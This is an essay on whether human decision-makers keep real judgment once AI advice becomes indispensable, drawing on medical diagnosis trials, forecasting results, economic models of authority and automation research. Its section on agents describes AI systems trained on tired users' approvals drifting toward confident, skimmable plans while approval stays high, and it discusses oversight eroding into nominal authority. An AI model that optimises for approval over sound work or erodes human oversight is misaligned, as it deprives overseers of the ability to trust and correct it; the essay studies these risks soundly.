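# Whether Human Decision-Makers Keep Real Judgment Once AI Advice Becomes Indispensable

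## What it means for a decision-maker to keep real judgment

Organisations that use AI to help with decisions usually leave the final say to a person. A diagnostic system suggests a diagnosis and a doctor confirms it. A planning system ranks the options and a commander or chief executive picks one. This keeps someone answerable for the result, but it guards against the system's mistakes only if that person can recognise a mistake and refuse to follow it. Both abilities become doubtful once the advice is better than what the person could produce alone and too complex for them to check. Psychologists, doctors, aviation researchers and economists have studied parts of this problem for decades, mostly with much simpler machines.

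### Who decides, and who controls the decision

The principal is the person or body with the right to decide, and an adviser, human or machine, works on the principal's behalf. Formal authority is the right to make the decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which usually lies with whoever has the relevant knowledge. Economists have a formal model of when different people hold the two.

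Suppose a company's directors approve every plan the chief executive brings them because none of them understands the business well enough to object. The directors have formal authority, but the chief executive has most of the real authority. The approvals alone don't prove this, since the plans may have been good, and the chief executive may have dropped the bad ones beforehand, expecting the board to see through them. Whether the directors have real judgment depends on what they would have done with a bad plan, so research on the subject needs cases where the advice is known to have been wrong.

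Advice is indispensable to a principal when deciding without it would be much worse or too slow. A minister who uses AI to summarise briefing papers could read the papers instead, but a minister who must decide by Monday morning whether to rescue a bank, working from an AI analysis of several million loans, has no such alternative. Such a principal can still reject a particular recommendation, but can no longer credibly threaten to dismiss the adviser.

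### Abilities that researchers can test

To keep real judgment, a decision-maker has to be able to notice when advice is bad and act on what they notice, and has to keep both abilities through years of relying on the system.

Noticing when advice is wrong depends on verification capacity, the ability to detect a specified error without help from the automated system. The definition refers to a specified error because this ability varies greatly between errors. A radiologist may always notice that a scan belongs to the wrong patient but have no way to tell that a risk estimate is ten points too high. Experimenters can measure verification capacity by planting known errors among correct recommendations, then counting how many of the errors people catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

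Acting on one's own judgment usually means overriding the system by rejecting its warning or recommendation. An override takes time, permission and usually an alternative to the recommendation. Even small obstacles can make people less likely to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. In a hospital or a ministry, a person may also have to justify the override in writing and deal with an irritated superior.

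Both abilities tend to weaken over time. Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, makes people less able to notice. Alert fatigue is a decline in responsiveness to warnings after repeated exposure to ones that did not matter. A doctor who has it may understand a warning and still click past it. Testing for either means going back to the same people months or years later, which few researchers have had the chance to do with current AI. Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research on sustained use of chatbots.

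Recognizing an error and having the power to act on it are separate abilities, and a decision-maker may have only one of them. A junior officer may see the error but lack the authority to stop the operation. A head of government who can stop almost anything may not notice that something is wrong.

### Four outcomes, and a trade between two kinds of error

Each recommendation is either good or bad, and the principal either follows or rejects it. A recommendation is good if following it offers better prospects than rejecting it, given what anyone could have known at the time, so good advice can still turn out badly.

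In an invented example, two decision-makers receive the same 1,000 recommendations, 900 good and 100 bad. The wary one rejects 60% of the bad recommendations and 10% of the good. The trusting one rejects 30% of the bad and 2% of the good.

| | Principal follows it | Principal rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice (900) | Benefit gained: wary 810, trusting 882 | Benefit lost: wary 90, trusting 18 |
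| Bad advice (100) | Error adopted: wary 40, trusting 70 | Error caught: wary 60, trusting 30 |

The trusting principal makes fewer mistakes overall, 88 against 130, yet adopts 70 errors where the wary one adopts 40. Neither has the better discrimination ability, meaning how well a person tells correct advice from incorrect advice. A standard measure of it, from signal detection theory, is

d′ = z(share of bad advice rejected) − z(share of good advice rejected),

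where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The wary principal's figure is 0.25 + 1.28 and the trusting principal's is −0.52 + 2.05, and both come to 1.53. What separates them is response bias, a person's general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality.

A campaign to make staff trust a system, or a scandal that makes them distrust it, may change how readily they accept its advice without changing how well they tell good advice from bad. One kind of error then becomes less common and the other more common. In the example, trusting staff accept 72 more pieces of good advice but also adopt 30 more errors, so wariness is better only if adopting an error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as losing the benefit of a piece of good advice. An override rate alone doesn't show how good people's judgment is, since a high rate may reflect either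 skill at spotting errors or a general reluctance to accept advice.

When the adviser improves, the principal looks worse at overriding it, even if the principal is exactly as discerning as before. If only 10 of the thousand recommendations are bad, the wary principal rejects 6 of the bad ones and 99 good ones, so the share of overrides that are right falls from about 40% to about 6%.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of both errors from aviation and monitoring tasks that used older, non-AI automation. They also cite evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Following a wrong recommendation belongs in the table's bottom left cell.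 Missing what the system failed to flag has no obvious cell, because the system recommended nothing, but it fits the same cell if silence counts as advice that all is well.

### How good the advice had become by late 2026

Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science* in October 2026, alongside an announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier paper from the project, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or machine being tested asks questions, orders examinations and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file and releases information on request. MAI-DxO works through each case with a simulated panel of clinical experts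 and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

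Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, had objected that in the 2025 version of the study the cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists without search engines or colleagues to consult, and the vendor was evaluating its own product. The October figures partly address the complaints about extreme cases and the lack of reference tools. The physicians still worked without specialist teams, and a simulation cannot show whether patients would do better. A separate team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center used actual emergency department cases in some of its experiments. In those cases, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

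For a general physician alone with a very hard case, advice of this quality fits the definition of indispensable. But the most natural way to check it, comparing it with their own diagnosis, wouldn't help. A doctor who overrode the system whenever the two differed would always end up with their own diagnosis, and so would score 36%. Checking a diagnosis may be easier than producing one, however. In one of the Harvard cases, the model's output correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition, might explain what was wrong with the patient. A doctor who would never have thought of lupus could still go back to the records and see whether it fits. Microsoft's comparison doesn't show how often doctors would manage that, because it scored the physicians and the system separately.

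Forecasting is closer to the daily work of executives and officials, and a team of the best AI bots now does it about as well as a team of professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the prediction platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value was 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so a decision-maker who picks AI forecasters carelessly gets much worse advice than one who picks well.

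In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that the Forecasting Research Institute now puts AI agents roughly level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. A government with ten professional forecasters on call could perhaps do without AI agents, but few decision-makers have that many forecasters, and even fewer can wait for them to confer.

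### Judgments of fact and judgments of purpose

Diagnoses and forecasts are judgments of fact, such as what is wrong with a patient or whether a bill will pass, and tests or events eventually show whether they were right. Judgments of purpose are about whether we want an outcome, and no test can show that a town should have preferred a new clinic to a bypass. An AI system could be far better than the person it advises at questions of fact and still have no claim to settle questions of purpose, which suggests a tidy division of labour.

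In practice, questions of fact and questions of purpose arrive mixed together. Microsoft also tested a version of MAI-DxO tuned to limit testing costs, and EconoTimes put its accuracy on the complex cases at 81%, two points below the headline score. Whether cheaper testing is worth two points of accuracy is a question of purpose. A doctor who sees only the recommended next test may not know that someone has already made that choice. Advice can also change people's purposes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their own opinions moved towards the views the model suggested. A decision-maker could therefore get every fact right and still lose real authority over the purposes.

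### Why medicine supplies most of the evidence

Filling in the four cells requires many decisions, a record of what the adviser recommended and what the person did, and a later check on who was right. Hospitals have all three, because doctors make the same kinds of decision thousands of times, their software can log each warning and override, and biopsies, follow-up visits or the course of the disease often show who was right. A cabinet or board makes decisions rarely and often in private, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out.

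Hospitals can also arrange for independent judgment, formed before seeing the AI's recommendation or without seeing it at all. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, though EconoTimes found no start date. Medicine mostly tests judgment of fact, since doctor and patient usually agree that the patient should get well.

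### Three answers

On one view, decision-makers keep the formal right to decide, but real authority passes to the AI system and whoever shapes it, and decision-makers catch fewer and fewer errors even though they still have the power to override it. Bengio and colleagues report a related worry among researchers, that weaker decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, but they call such society-wide effects highly speculative.

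Others expect judgment to adapt. People would stop producing answers themselves and become good at setting the task, verifying the result and overseeing the system. Margondai and colleagues recommend this change but concede that labour-market data barely show it happening. If this view is right, people's ability to discriminate between good and bad advice should hold up even where their unaided skill declines.

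The remaining answer is that the power to overrule AI is seldom worth keeping. With a good enough adviser, most overrides reject good advice, and a person who insists on making the final decision does more harm than good. The wary principal, for example, overrode the adviser 105 times and rejected good advice in 99 of those cases.

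## The argument that human authority becomes nominal

The idea that a ruler can hold every formal power and still control very little is much older than AI. In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, compared a political master dealing with trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was true of any master, whether a voting public, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king. Economists and psychologists have since explained how rulers could lose control this way even when nobody is disloyal, and recent writers have extended their reasoning to AI.

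### Amateurs and experts

Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom. By Weber's account, the king's officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch was especially helpless because everything he knew came from his officials, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism of them. Officials kept their knowledge secret wherever they could and preferred a badly informed parliament.

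Weber thought officials had power because they knew things their masters could not find out for themselves, not simply because they were indispensable. Slaves were indispensable in economies that depended on their labour, yet they had no power. By the same reasoning, a principal might be unable to manage without an AI system and still control it completely, so long as its work was easy to check.

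Power can also end up with someone other than the expert. Weber observed that a well-ordered bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it, and that an occupying enemy need only replace the people at the top. If a cabinet comes to depend on an AI system, real authority could similarly pass to whoever trains the system or writes its instructions.

### Why a sensible principal checks less

Weber described the ruler's position but did not work out how much a ruler should try to find out. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) built on his account in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, with a model for working this out.

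In the model, a principal and an adviser have several projects to choose from, which look alike until someone investigates. Some would do so much harm that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal and the adviser both investigate. With probability E, the principal learns what every project is worth, and with probability e, the adviser does. If the principal learns this, they pick the project they like best. Otherwise, they do best to approve whatever the adviser proposes. If neither learns anything, no project is chosen.

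Let the principal's favourite project be worth 1 to them. The adviser's favourite is worth α to the principal on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both parties prefer the same one. Aghion and Tirole were thinking of advisers such as managers, who may favour projects that help their careers. For an AI system, α is also below 1 if its developers trained it towards something slightly different from what the principal wants.

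If investigating costs E²/2, so that each step towards certainty costs more than the last, the principal's expected payoff is

E + (1 − E)eα − E²/2.

Here E is what the principal gains from knowing the facts, (1 − E)eα is what they gain from approving the adviser's proposals, and E²/2 is the cost of investigating. Raising E a little brings the principal's favourite project more often, but it also replaces proposals that were already worth αe on average. The net gain per unit of E is therefore 1 − αe, and the marginal cost is E. The principal should stop where the two are equal, at

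E = 1 − αe.

So the principal should investigate less when the adviser is better informed or when their interests are closer. The table shows the effect of improving the adviser from e = 0.5 to e = 0.95 while α stays at 0.9.

| Share of decisions in which | Weaker adviser (e = 0.5) | Stronger adviser (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| the principal decides from their own knowledge, E | 55% | 14.5% |
| the principal acts on the adviser's word, (1 − E)e | 22.5% | 81.2% |
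| neither knows enough, and nothing happens | 22.5% | 4.3% |

The principal's formal powers are the same in both columns, but the share of decisions they make on the adviser's word rises from about 23% to 81%. Their expected payoff, after subtracting the cost of investigating, rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Relying more on the adviser is sensible, since a principal who kept investigating 55% of the time out of a sense of duty would get only 0.78.

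Overload and urgency both give a principal reason to investigate less. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal whose burden depends on the total investigating they do across several subordinates. With ten advisers as good as the stronger one, such a principal should investigate each with a probability of only about 1.5%. When delay is harmful, the principal should investigate briefly or, if α is high enough, not at all.

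In the model, human advisers put in less effort if they expect the boss to overrule them, which gives the boss a further reason not to do so. But an AI system is unlikely to respond this way, so a boss can probably check its advice without making it less thorough.

### When the principal trusts the adviser too much

Aghion and Tirole's model assumes the principal knows α, which real principals have to estimate. If a principal believes α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, then in the version with two serious projects, the principal approves the wrong one in about 11% of decisions with the weaker adviser and 41% with the stronger one.

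Misplaced trust leaves the principal worse off by (0.9 − 0.5)²e²/2 than investigating the right amount would. The loss is 0.020 with the weaker adviser and 0.072 with the stronger one, so the same misjudgment does 3.6 times as much harm. The principal also has fewer chances to discover the mistake with the stronger adviser. They can compare the adviser's favourite option with their own only when both of them know the facts, which happens in 27.5% of decisions with the weaker adviser and about 14% with the stronger one.

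A principal who learns nothing can sometimes still have power, though. Approving every proposal makes sense in the model because the adviser's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider what happens if one of the adviser's possible favourites would do harm. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the adviser produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A minister could do the same with an AI system, but only if the minister, or someone the minister trusts, can verify the evidence.

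The principal in the model also gets the full benefit of checking and bears the full burden, unlike an employee who reviews AI output for an organisation. Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, and two colleagues in Toronto, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, modelled how an organisation should divide authority between an AI system and people who need a reason to make an effort. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) described the danger that people will stop paying attention. The three economists concluded that an organisation that needs its people to stay alert may do better with a less reliable AI, because people try harder when their own work is more likely to matter.

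Aghion and Tirole's formula gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Suppose a reviewer cares about the outcome 80% as much as the organisation does and bears all the effort of checking, with α still at 0.9. The organisation can then expect a payoff of 0.80 without AI. An AI with e = 0.5 lowers the payoff to 0.69 because it leads the reviewer to check less. With e = 0.95 the payoff is 0.87, higher than with no AI, even though the reviewer investigates only about 12% of the time. On these numbers, organisations may have a reason to hold back the AI's reliability for a while, but that reason disappears once the AI is good enough.

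### Why checking gets harder

In these calculations, the adviser improves while the effort needed to check its advice stays the same. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to expect that effort to rise in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about operators in industrial plants whose job had changed from controlling a process to watching a computer control it.

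A plant's managers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this monitoring task impossible. If the computer takes more into account than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them, and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the managers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust the operator's judgment of the results.

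Operators who no longer ran the plant by hand lost manual skill and found it harder to recall knowledge they rarely used. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on skills their operators had learned before automation, which the next generation would not have. Operators would also have to take over after a failure, when the process is usually behaving strangely and needs more skill than normal. Manual operators sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which someone taking over in an emergency cannot do.

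A loss of skill makes investigating take more effort. If the effort doubles, a principal with the stronger adviser should investigate about 7% of the time instead of 14.5%, which gives them even less practice. Bainbridge's remedies also have drawbacks. People who must follow a computer's decisions in detail need one whose methods and speed they can follow, even if a less transparent one would be more efficient. The systems that fail least often may also need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little experience of failure.

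*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. The user has to approve one action after another while the agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its work faster than anyone can read them. After enough approval requests, users stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them.

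They also describe a process that could lower α itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more such plans, whether or not the work behind them is sound. The adviser's interests would then diverge from the principal's while the approval rate stayed high, and the principal would see no reason to check more.

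Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not measure it. Some of their evidence on declining ability is also weak. They cite a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but Margondai and colleagues treat that study as suggestive at most. The study had 54 participants, and other researchers have published a comment documenting problems in its analysis and reporting.

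### Rules that require a human

Governments have often responded to fears about automated decisions by insisting that a person take part. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents that call for human involvement. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm's recommendations. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none defines it precisely.

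An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every result. Discretion requires more of officials, and Green found that they often used it badly. London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. American judges overrode tools that estimate whether a defendant is dangerous, but often to detain people the tools recommended releasing. But Green also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

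*State v. Loomis* shows how formal authority can become a legal fiction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't be useful or improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences.

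Green thinks such rules can do harm as well as fail, because they make people feel safe about algorithms they might otherwise reject and shift blame to the algorithms' users. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's vendors blamed its users, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigation. The investigators had the formal authority and took the blame, although the chief and the vendors had decided which system to use and how it worked.

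Much of this evidence concerns front-line officials using fairly simple scoring tools, and Green considers it an open question how much oversight could improve. The survey therefore supports the claim that governments have relied on untested human review more strongly than the claim that no form of review could work.

### Pressure on those who keep checking

A cautious principal might decide to check more than the formula recommends and accept the disadvantages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would make this hard to sustain. Companies with strict human oversight would fall behind rivals that let AI decide more, and governments would face similar pressure from other governments. Over time, the companies and governments that relied more on AI would displace those that resisted.

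In this account, human authority could become nominal without AI systems rebelling or conspiring. Politicians would still make the decisions, at least on paper, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. If they wanted the AI's work reviewed, the reviewers might need AI as well.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that formal rights would count for less. Governments have had to care about their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators. The people who carry out orders can also refuse to. If AI did this work, voters would keep their rights but lose much of their leverage, much as citizens have less influence over governments funded by oil revenue. This argument is in slight tension with Weber's remark about slaves, since it treats being needed as a source of influence. Soldiers and officials who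 can refuse orders do have more leverage than slaves, but that comes from their ability to refuse as much as from being needed.

Kulveit and colleagues make a prediction about whole societies that nobody can test directly yet. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and other accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. A technical obstacle, a serious accident or a political backlash could slow the process and give people time to develop better ways of checking AI advice. So far, though, the advice has kept improving, as the forecasting results show.

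### What the argument needs to be true

The whole argument depends on seven empirical claims, each of which evidence could overturn.

| Claim | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Deciding without AI becomes much worse or too slow. | Principals without AI do about as well on the same decisions, with the same deadlines. |
| People check less as the advice improves. | The AI becomes more accurate and people go on checking just as thoroughly. |
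| Checking advice is nearly as hard as producing it. | People who could not produce the right answer still catch most planted errors. |
| Relying on AI weakens the ability to check it. | After years of use, people catch planted errors as often as they did at the start. |
| Principals trust AI more than its record justifies, and do not find out. | Later audits of unchecked decisions turn up no more errors than the principals expected. |
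| Competition punishes careful checking. | Organisations that check strictly keep up with rivals that do not. |
| Nobody else catches what the principal misses. | Rival advisers or outside critics expose errors in time to change the decision. |

The danger comes from errors that the principal neither expects nor catches, so the argument's claims about checking, fading skill and misplaced trust matter most. Better advice and less checking are not worrying by themselves, because a principal who rightly trusts an excellent adviser gives up some control and gets better decisions in return.

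The evidence for those claims is mixed. Recruiters in one experiment checked less when the AI was better, as the model predicts, but that does not show how hard checking is. In the lupus case, confirming the diagnosis may have been easier than thinking of it. One much-disputed study of fading skill found that doctors detected fewer growths in unassisted colonoscopies after getting used to AI. But Margondai and colleagues also cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

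Mitchell and colleagues doubt that such precedents apply to agents. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of an unfolding plan. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it does not show whether people get worse at supervising them over time.

Organisations that check AI advice could lose out to competitors simply because checking takes time. They would also be at a disadvantage if human involvement made the results worse, and Margondai and colleagues report that a person working with an AI often does worse than the better of the two would alone. But most of the experiments behind that finding used simpler systems than today's, and experiments cannot show whether careful organisations actually lose customers, or wars in the case of militaries.

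Max Weber described how rulers tried to limit their dependence on experts by setting up councils. Officials presented formal position papers and other members gave reasoned opinions, so that the experts would check one another. Weber thought it impossible to say in general how well the councils had worked, and rulers gave them up once they wanted quick, unified decisions more than thorough preparation. A decision-maker today could consult AI systems from several companies, which would help as long as the systems did not all make the same mistakes.

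## The arguments that judgment adapts, or that overruling AI is seldom worth keeping

People who expect judgment to adapt to AI see an AI system as one more expert, and they argue that a leader's skill is knowing which experts to trust and how far. The rulers Weber described knew less than their officials, but they could set experts against one another, ask who stood to gain from a piece of advice, and remember whose advice had worked before. Similarly, a president cannot redo the work of the central bank's economists, and patients choose surgeons without knowing how to operate.

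Others agree that leaders can pick good advisers but doubt that they should keep overruling them. They argue that an organisation that insists on a human veto over a more accurate system gives up accuracy for the appearance of control.

### How a novice can judge an expert

In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. John Hardwig wrote in 1985 that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman (2001) disagreed in *Experts*, arguing that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking those reasons are good. He imagined a novice facing two experts who contradict each other, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts'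 interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments give a novice only limited help in judging an expert. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check them. The novice can still watch a debate, and if one expert answers every point while the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman trusted quick, smooth replies much less, since a practised debater can give them regardless. A language model always replies quickly and smoothly, and can produce a rebuttal to almost anything whether or not it is right. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained real errors. An AI system's argument is most useful when it leads to something the decision-maker can look up, such as an old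 entry in a patient's file.

Agreement among experts looks like better evidence, but Goldman showed that it can be worth nothing. Suppose expert X believes some hypothesis H. Anyone who learns this should multiply the odds they give H by

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false).

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, they should multiply the odds again by

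P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, the second ratio equals 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. The followers may be as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

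If two AI systems each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a principal with no prior view should be 90% confident in a yes from one of them. If the other also answers yes and the two make their mistakes independently, confidence should rise to 98.8%. But if the second system repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes, confidence should rise only to 93.5%. Real systems from different companies have learned from much of the same text by similar methods, so a principal who consults three of them may get far fewer than three independent opinions.

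A single model playing several experts is closer still to the guru. Bokov and colleagues had models write opinions as different medical specialists and then combine them into a joint report. The joint reports scored better than the main specialist's first opinion, so the extra rounds of review seem to have helped. But those rounds don't turn one source into several, and Bokov and colleagues warn against treating consensus as a measure of quality.

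Benchmark scores and reports from outside evaluators are the nearest equivalents, for AI systems, to the degrees, licences and references that third parties give people. A medical examination is informative partly because people who pass it can usually do many things it does not test. AI systems' abilities are much less even, so a pass is weaker evidence of what else they can do. The tests also have faults. Margondai and colleagues report that 6.5% of the questions in one widely used benchmark had errors in the answer key, and that models had apparently memorised parts of a popular coding test.

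Using AI systems to appraise one another may not help much. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes an experiment in which five leading models interpreted a brain scan and then graded all five interpretations. One model mistook a blocked artery for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. The models did not agree on what the scan showed, and their grades showed signs of bias towards their own answers. The experiment used only one scan, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

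An expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but its developer has a product to sell. A principal can easily learn who the developer is, but will find it much harder to learn how the developer's interests affected the training. Goldman thought biases that run through a whole field were the hardest for outsiders to detect.

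Goldman considered track records perhaps the best available evidence of expertise. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has expertise without acquiring any of it.

AI advisers are unusually easy to judge this way because an organisation can run the same system on thousands of cases and keep every answer, whereas nobody can test a central banker on a thousand banking crises. The Metaculus forecasting comparison provides this kind of record for questions whose answers did not exist when the systems made their forecasts. Such a record should reduce the misplaced trust that does so much damage in Aghion and Tirole's model.

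A track record also has limits. It belongs to one version of a system, and developers replace versions within months. Deciding which past cases resemble the present one takes some expertise, and a government deciding whether to go to war may have no similar cases to consult. Goldman was also addressing a different problem, how to choose between two experts. A principal who knows that a system's recommendations are right 95% of the time has good reason to use it, but cannot tell from that figure which ones are wrong.

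### What people have learned from AI

If judgment adapts, people should also get better at the work by watching a superior machine do it. The best evidence that they can comes from the board game Go, in which DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. It used a later program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen.

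The quality of professional Go play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began departing from familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, the moves that made these departures scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, the gap was only about 0.09 points.

The players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would not help. About 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's, and those moves improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by move 21 almost every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended moves. They seem to have learned something about Go itself, although comparing the years before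 and after 2016 cannot rule out every other cause.

Go is a favourable case. The rules never change, each game ends in a clear result, and professionals must compete without the program, so they have every reason to learn from it. An official whose AI system is always on hand has less reason. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning logic puzzles, distinguishes AI use that preserves the mental work that learning requires from AI use that replaces it. It cautions that success with AI does not necessarily become lasting skill. Shin and colleagues measured how well people play Go and did not ask them to spot a bad recommendation from the program.

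Clinics in Kenya provide a test closer to everyday decisions. Penda Health runs primary care clinics, mostly in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training see patients on their own. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the officer's notes during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red verdict, so officers record their own judgment before they see the verdict. A red verdict opens a window that the officer must acknowledge but can then disregard.

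*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 20,589 visits to officers who had the tool with 18,990 visits to officers who did not. Physicians who rated a sample of the records, without knowing which group each visit came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and Goldman argues that novices should consider this kind of interest when deciding whom to trust.

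For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and logged the verdicts it would have given. Its first verdict was red in 45–50% of their visits throughout the study. Among officers who could see the verdicts, the share fell from 45% to 35%, so they seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool flagged them. Some of the fall may have come only from officers learning to write notes that avoid a red verdict, since the tool assesses what they write down.

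Whether the officers learned to notice the tool's mistakes is a separate question. The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green. A careful officer would treat green as weak reassurance, but the study did not measure how many did.

In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range of 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate in the AI group. The tool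 therefore improved what officers wrote and planned, but the trial could not establish that patients recovered more often. Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit.

Michigan Public (2026) described one visit in which AI Consult seems to have mattered a great deal. An officer named Njeri heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed the defect. The tool works only from typed notes and could not have heard the heartbeat, so its help depended on her examination.

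### How fast organisations change

In the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, AI Consult made little difference to what officers did. They ended 35–40% of visits with a red verdict still in place, about the same share as colleagues who never saw the verdicts. Penda then chose staff in each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions, and told each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. The share of visits ending with a red verdict fell to about 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in the period that followed, compared with a statistically uncertain 4% in the first month.

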